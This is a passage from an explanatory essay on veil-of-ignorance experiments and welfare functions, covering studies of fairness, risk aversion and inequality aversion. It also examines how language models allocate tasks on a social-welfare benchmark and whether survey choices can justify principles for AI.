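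Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, ran five online studies with 2,508 people in the UK. Each participant harvested trees for a bonus in a group with three bots, which participants in four of the studies believed were human. Each player had a field, and some fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which sent it to the dense fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose. The rest chose behind the veil and learned which field they had afterwards.

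*How can we build human values into AI?*, an article by two of the researchers (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), reports that almost 75% of people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged. It gives two conflicting figures for people who knew their field, almost 25% and about half the veil group's share. The research paper's first study fits the lower figure better. In that study, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged by 9.3. If 75% chose this behind the veil, the odds were 3 to 1, and dividing by 9.3 gives odds of about 0.32, or a share of about 24%. The effect was smaller in the next three studies, where the veil multiplied the odds by 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5.

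After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which rule they would choose if they played again. For some people, the rule that had helped them would now help somebody else. In the second study, 66% of these people in the veil group stuck with helping the disadvantaged, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start. For the rule of collecting as many trees as possible, the figures were 29% and 33%. But the extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost no money by keeping their rule.

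Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people behind the veil thought more about fairness than about their own risk. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. This comparison is biased towards fairness, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and explanations usually match the choice already made.

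Two of the studies give more reason for doubt. In one, participants knew that the other players were bots, which gain nothing from trees, yet the veil still made participants more likely to help the disadvantaged. Someone protecting herself against getting a sparse field would have done the same. In the other, the researchers called the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" and described them only with bar charts. The veil then had no clear effect, so its effect seems to depend partly on words such as "disadvantaged".

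We also can't tell from these choices how much extra weight people give the worst-off. Suppose the four fields yield 10, 20, 30 and 40 trees, and the assistant can add either 6 to the poorest field or 10 to the richest. Maximin favours helping the poorest field. So does Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², under which the total rises by 2.6 if the poorest field gets the trees and 0.6 if the richest does. A sum of square roots also favours the poorest field, with gains of 0.84 and 0.75. Someone who adds up welfare could make the same choice if extra trees are worth less to people who already have many.

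### A veil that favours the larger total

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) found that the veil made people more utilitarian. The researchers tested this with a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy decision about self-driving cars and a real donation. In the donation study, according to Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), participants could give $200 to a charity that would cure one American of blindness or to a charity in India. Participants in the veil group were told that, of the people who could benefit, they had a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being an Indian. They were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

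The donation doesn't test the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls, even though the result appears to favor Harsanyi. As in Thoma's rescue case, each person faces only two possible results, so even a very cautious observer prefers the better odds. The two options tie under maximin, because somebody stays blind either way. The harvesting game had four levels of advantage, so a cautious observer could give up some of the total to improve the worst outcome. The same person could therefore help the disadvantaged harvesters and choose the more effective charity.

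Huang and colleagues report that probabilistic reasoning doesn't explain their results, which they attribute to impartial thinking. That is a good reason to use the veil to counter favouritism, but it doesn't show which welfare function an impartial person should use when some people end up moderately well off and others badly off.

### A high average with a floor

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested whether people behind the veil would agree unanimously and whether they would choose the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) describe the wider project in *Choosing Justice*. Groups of students in the United States, Canada and Poland discussed how to distribute income. In most of the experiments, each student then received a randomly assigned income class. In others, the students earned money at a task they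 knew nothing about when they chose.

The groups could choose to maximise the lowest income, as Rawls recommended, or the average income, as Harsanyi recommended. They could also maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income or limiting the gap between rich and poor. About 78% of the groups chose the average with a guaranteed minimum. Many students worried that having no minimum would lead to hunger and crime, and that setting it too high would weaken the incentive to work. One student wanted everyone to have "the basic things" and said they didn't really care after that.

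The students' rule gives absolute priority to anyone below the floor and no extra weight to anyone above it. Once everybody is above the floor, it permits large gains for others that cause a small loss to the poorest, which maximin forbids. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that some of Rawls's arguments for maximin were really arguments for insurance against calamity.

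The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. In the three North American locations, the average floor was between $10,269 and $11,272 a year, slightly above the experiment's poverty line of $10,000. In Poland it was $19,733. A developer who adopted the students' rule would still have to choose the level of the floor. Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer participants a floor but recommend testing one. Some participants might have preferred it to both of the rules they were offered.

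### The best compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum of people's gains with their product, which is called the Nash product or Nash welfare. US participants read about three health proposals for three equally large groups and chose the "best compromise". In one example, a proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the others, while another cuts it by $51 for everyone. The unequal proposal has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the equal one has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.

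Some participants saw charts that showed the sum as the total area of a proposal's bars or the product as the volume of a box. The table shows what people chose when the rules disagreed and how often they picked the best proposal when the rules agreed.

| Charts | Larger product | Larger sum | Best by both, when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
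| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

People who chose at random would pick each proposal 33% of the time. Without charts, participants picked the proposal the rules agreed on only slightly more often than that, so many of them probably didn't follow the numbers. With charts, they did follow the numbers, and most chose the proposal with the larger product even when the chart displayed the sum.

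These choices could also reflect a wish for a floor on every group's gain, which would often favor the same proposals as the product. Every gain in these scenarios was 1, 51 or 101, and with those values the proposal with the larger sum can have the smaller product only if it leaves at least one group with a gain of 1. Moore and colleagues did find the same trend with gains drawn at random between 1 and 101, and participants also preferred the product to maximin and to a sum with a penalty for inequality. But the request for a "compromise" may have discouraged proposals that gave one group almost nothing.

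Nash welfare depends on where the scale's zero is set, so a system that learned to "maximise the product" from these choices would also have to learn whether people count only each group's gains or also what the group already has.

### Whether risk aversion predicts inequality aversion

Harsanyi's observer has the same attitude to inequality between people as to her own risks. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, tested whether real people do too. They recruited 300 people to represent the UK population and described five lives to them, from a happy, healthy person with an ideal job to a lonely person too ill to work. Participants typically rated life satisfaction in the five lives at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10.

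Participants then faced two kinds of choice. In a medical decision, they could have a middling life for certain or gamble on a better or a worse one. As policymakers, they could give everybody the middling life or adopt a policy that made some people better off and others worse off. The policy would affect them too, but they didn't know how. The probability of the worse result started at one half, and the researchers lowered it until the participant accepted the gamble or the policy.

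If someone is indifferent when the worse result has probability p, then

loss in utility / gain in utility = (1 − p) / p.

In choices that didn't involve death, the typical participant refused a gamble that affected her own life when the chance of the worse result was one in two, but accepted it at one in five. When choosing for society, she accepted only when the chance fell to one in ten. Cooper and colleagues estimated from these answers that participants weighted the loss 2.2 times as much as the gain in the medical choices and 6.1 times as much in the policy choices.

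People's aversion to personal risk and their aversion to inequality had a correlation of 0.62, so the first accounts for about 38% of the variation in the second. Neither attitude was related to political views. Cooper and colleagues report that 73% of participants were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, but judging by the heading in their results table, this figure seems to include people who were equally averse to both.

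The difference between people's attitudes to risk and to inequality matters for policy. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45. Cooper and colleagues calculated the level that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. It was 6.80 using the median participant's attitude to personal risk and 5.69 using the median attitude to inequality. A system that learned only people's attitudes to personal risk would therefore accept more inequality than they do. These estimates are rough because people may treat tiny probabilities as larger than they are. With a typical correction for this, all the estimates are between 0.30 and 0.74 below the average.

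Buchak's view predicts this kind of gap, since she thinks we should be more cautious for strangers than many of us are for ourselves. But the policy left some people worse off than they would be under the equal alternative, so participants may have objected to causing harm rather than to inequality itself. An experiment comparing two unequal policies that leave no one worse off than before would help separate these motives.

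### Equal chances before and after a draw

Feldman and López Vargas (2023) found in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences* that most participants cared about both fair chances and unequal outcomes. An experiment in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) suggests that people's view of a fair division can change during a lottery.

Students in California divided lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. One of the 20 tickets would win $10 for the family that held it. A computer had already assigned ten tickets, for example eight to family A and two to family B, and the student assigned the other ten. Most often, students made the families' chances equal, in this example by giving two tickets to A and eight to B.

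The researchers then revealed whether the winning ticket was the computer's or the student's. If it was the student's, they unexpectedly let her reassign her ten tickets. In the main version of the experiment, students revised 68% of these choices, usually to give each family five tickets. Across four versions, students most often (44% of the time) equalised the overall chances first and then split the remaining tickets evenly. They chose equal overall chances and kept them only 17% of the time.

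Together, the steps favour one family, though each seems fair. Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to A and the student gives all of hers to B, so each family has a 50% chance. If the student instead plans to split her tickets evenly whenever one of them wins, A's chance rises to 75%, which is the computer's 50% plus half of the student's 50%.

None of these choices makes the outcome more equal, because one family always gets $10 and the other gets nothing. An ex post function that treats the families alike is therefore indifferent between all the ways of dividing the tickets, but the students were not indifferent. Before the draw, 47% of them refused to move all their tickets to the family they had favoured less, even if this raised the prize by $5. An ex ante function explains their first choice, but it explains the revision only if they ignore the computer's tickets, much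 as Diamond's planner would keep tossing coins if she forgot the first toss.

Andreoni and colleagues consider two explanations. The students may want equal overall chances but fail to stick to their plan, or they may follow a simple rule of treating people equally whenever luck has put them in different positions. To find out, the researchers let 72 students give up the opportunity to revise. On average, students wanted to give it up 41% of the time, wanted to keep it 30% of the time, and didn't mind either way the rest of the time.

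This seems to support the first explanation, but the students least likely to revise were the most eager to give up the opportunity to do so, perhaps to avoid answering twice. When students began with an even split of their own tickets, they gave up the opportunity 53% of the time and kept it 16%. When they began with equal overall chances, the figures were 42% and 34%. In another test, students had to plan both steps in advance, and many still asked for an even split later. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the simple rule is the most common attitude, though not the only one.

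This is a problem for any system that tries to learn one welfare function from people's choices. Choices made before the draw would teach it to equalise overall chances, while choices made afterwards would teach it to split whatever remains. Pooling them would produce a compromise that fits neither. More comparisons wouldn't help unless the system also recorded what people knew when they chose. Even then, the designer would have to decide whether the system should copy people's revisions or hold them to their original plan.

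### Language models as allocators

A language model that distributes scarce goods follows some pattern even if nobody has chosen a welfare function for it. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on dividing work among 12 recipients, all smaller language models of varying ability. Each model assigned mathematics and general-knowledge questions one at a time, and could give a question to another recipient if the first one failed. The questions came in 63 sequences of 50, arranged so that the same recipients tended to do well throughout a sequence.

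The benchmark treats each assigned task as a benefit to the recipient, like a chance to work. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody gets the same number of tasks and approaches 1 if one recipient gets them all. Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depends on the length of the recipients' responses. The overall score is

(1 − Gini) × efficiency.

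The table shows the three leading models, the lowest-ranked one and, for comparison, three simple rules. The scores differ slightly from the product of the other two columns, probably because they are averages over many sequences.

| Allocator | Score | 1 − Gini | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.13 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.04 | 0.531 | 59.38 |
| Kimi-K2-0711 | 28.48 | 0.637 | 47.61 |
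| GPT-5-High | 17.97 | 0.415 | 44.26 |
| Recipient with the fewest tasks so far | 36.46 | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| One of the most efficient recipients so far | 31.24 | 0.250 | 122.19 |
| Random choice | 27.63 | 0.817 | 33.80 |

Two of the simple rules scored higher than every model, and random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian tendency, but the table suggests that their choices were less principled. GPT-5-High distributed tasks far less equally than the rule that favours recipients with the fewest tasks, but was only slightly more efficient. An allocator designed only for efficiency could have been almost three times as efficient. Shi and colleagues found that this was partly because low-scoring models relied too much on the ability ratings they received at the start and too little on how the recipients actually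 performed.

The benchmark also uses "utilitarian" in an unusual way. If each task benefits its recipient equally, total welfare depends only on the number of tasks assigned, which is nearly the same however the allocator divides them. The total even rises when recipients fail, because the allocator then assigns the task again. The efficient rule maximises output per unit of cost, which may benefit someone other than the recipients. An employer who gives all the work to the most productive person is not adding up benefits to workers, in the way that a clinic treating the most patients per dollar adds up benefits to patients.

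Small changes to the prompt changed the results. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of explanation, its equality measure fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. They also tried four kinds of persuasion on ten models. Promising rewards for equality and threatening penalties for inequality each raised the equality measure by 0.08 on average, and lowered efficiency by about 7 and 6 points respectively. Appeals to social norms raised equality by 0.03, and appeals to fairness as a value raised it by 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most strongly to threats, which raised its equality measure by 0.23 and cut its efficiency by 18 points.

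The pattern can also change with the question. When Moore and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the best compromise between health proposals, it preferred the product to the sum even more strongly than people did. But in the scenarios with gains of 1, 51 and 101, when one proposal was best by both rules, GPT-4 usually chose it no more often than chance, so it wasn't reliably following either rule. GPT-4 and the benchmark's models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. A developer who wants a particular welfare function would still do better to specify it than to rely on the model's default.

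### Whether the choices justify a principle

Weidinger and colleagues took the idea of using the veil for AI from their co-author Iason Gabriel. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argued that developers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, instead of trying to identify the true moral theory. One way to find such principles is to ask what people would agree to behind the veil, where nobody can adjust a principle to suit themselves.

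Such an agreement is hypothetical. If the clinic refuses to treat Bob, it can't tell him that he accepted the rule, only that he would have accepted it if he hadn't known who he was. A defender can reply that the veil is a test of fairness, not a contract. But then it is less clear why the number of people who choose a rule should matter. A survey adds little if a good argument already shows that the rule is fair, and without such an argument, 75% of participants could be wrong.

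Frohlich and Oppenheimer give the best reason to run experiments anyway. They think philosophers who reason alone can't set aside their own interests and experiences, and that this is why Harsanyi and Rawls reached different conclusions after imagining the same kind of choice. But they accept that their students' choices matter ethically only if the experiment made the students impartial, so they checked whether the choices depended on the students' backgrounds. Polish and North American students had different attitudes to risk and to the role of the individual, yet under the same conditions 9 of 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose a floor.

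This is good evidence that choosing a floor wasn't a local habit, but it can't rule out a bias that everybody shares. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that choices behind the veil reflect cognitive biases about risks with unknown probabilities. According to the article, starting from a moral theory doesn't avoid the problem, because we test theories against intuitions shaped by the same biases. The most we can hope for is that our principles fit our judgments about cases.

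Weidinger and colleagues treat people's willingness to keep a principle that no longer benefits them as a sign of authority. This willingness shows that the choice was more than self-interest, but a stable judgment can still be hard to defend. Andreoni and colleagues' students kept revising their divisions after experiencing both situations, and none mentioned any tension between their choices.

Inferring a moral theory from a few dilemmas is also risky. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their experiments support consequentialist ethics. By the same reasoning, the harvesting game would support giving priority to the worst-off. The same cautious person could make both sets of choices, so each team's conclusion depends heavily on the options it offered.

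Even if people behind the veil would choose Rawls's principles, the principles might not apply to an AI company, because Rawls meant them for a society's basic institutions. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute about whether those institutions include private corporations or only bodies with legal power to coerce people. If they include only the latter, the principles could govern a state's use of AI to distribute benefits but not a company's chatbot.

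In an interview for Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel said that experiments like theirs can't by themselves determine the principles for AI, and that choosing those principles requires democratically legitimate methods. They still consider priority for the worst-off a good starting point.

Democratic methods also need a rule for combining people's views. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained an AI system to redistribute money among players in a way that would win their votes. According to the University of Exeter, players preferred its policy to equal shares and to shares in proportion to contributions. Google DeepMind (2022) explained that the policy rewarded players who gave a larger share of their starting money. It also acknowledged that majority voting puts the majority's preferences ahead of the minority's. In this experiment,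 the minority were the players who started with more money. If the poorer players had been the minority, the same training could have produced a policy that neglected them.
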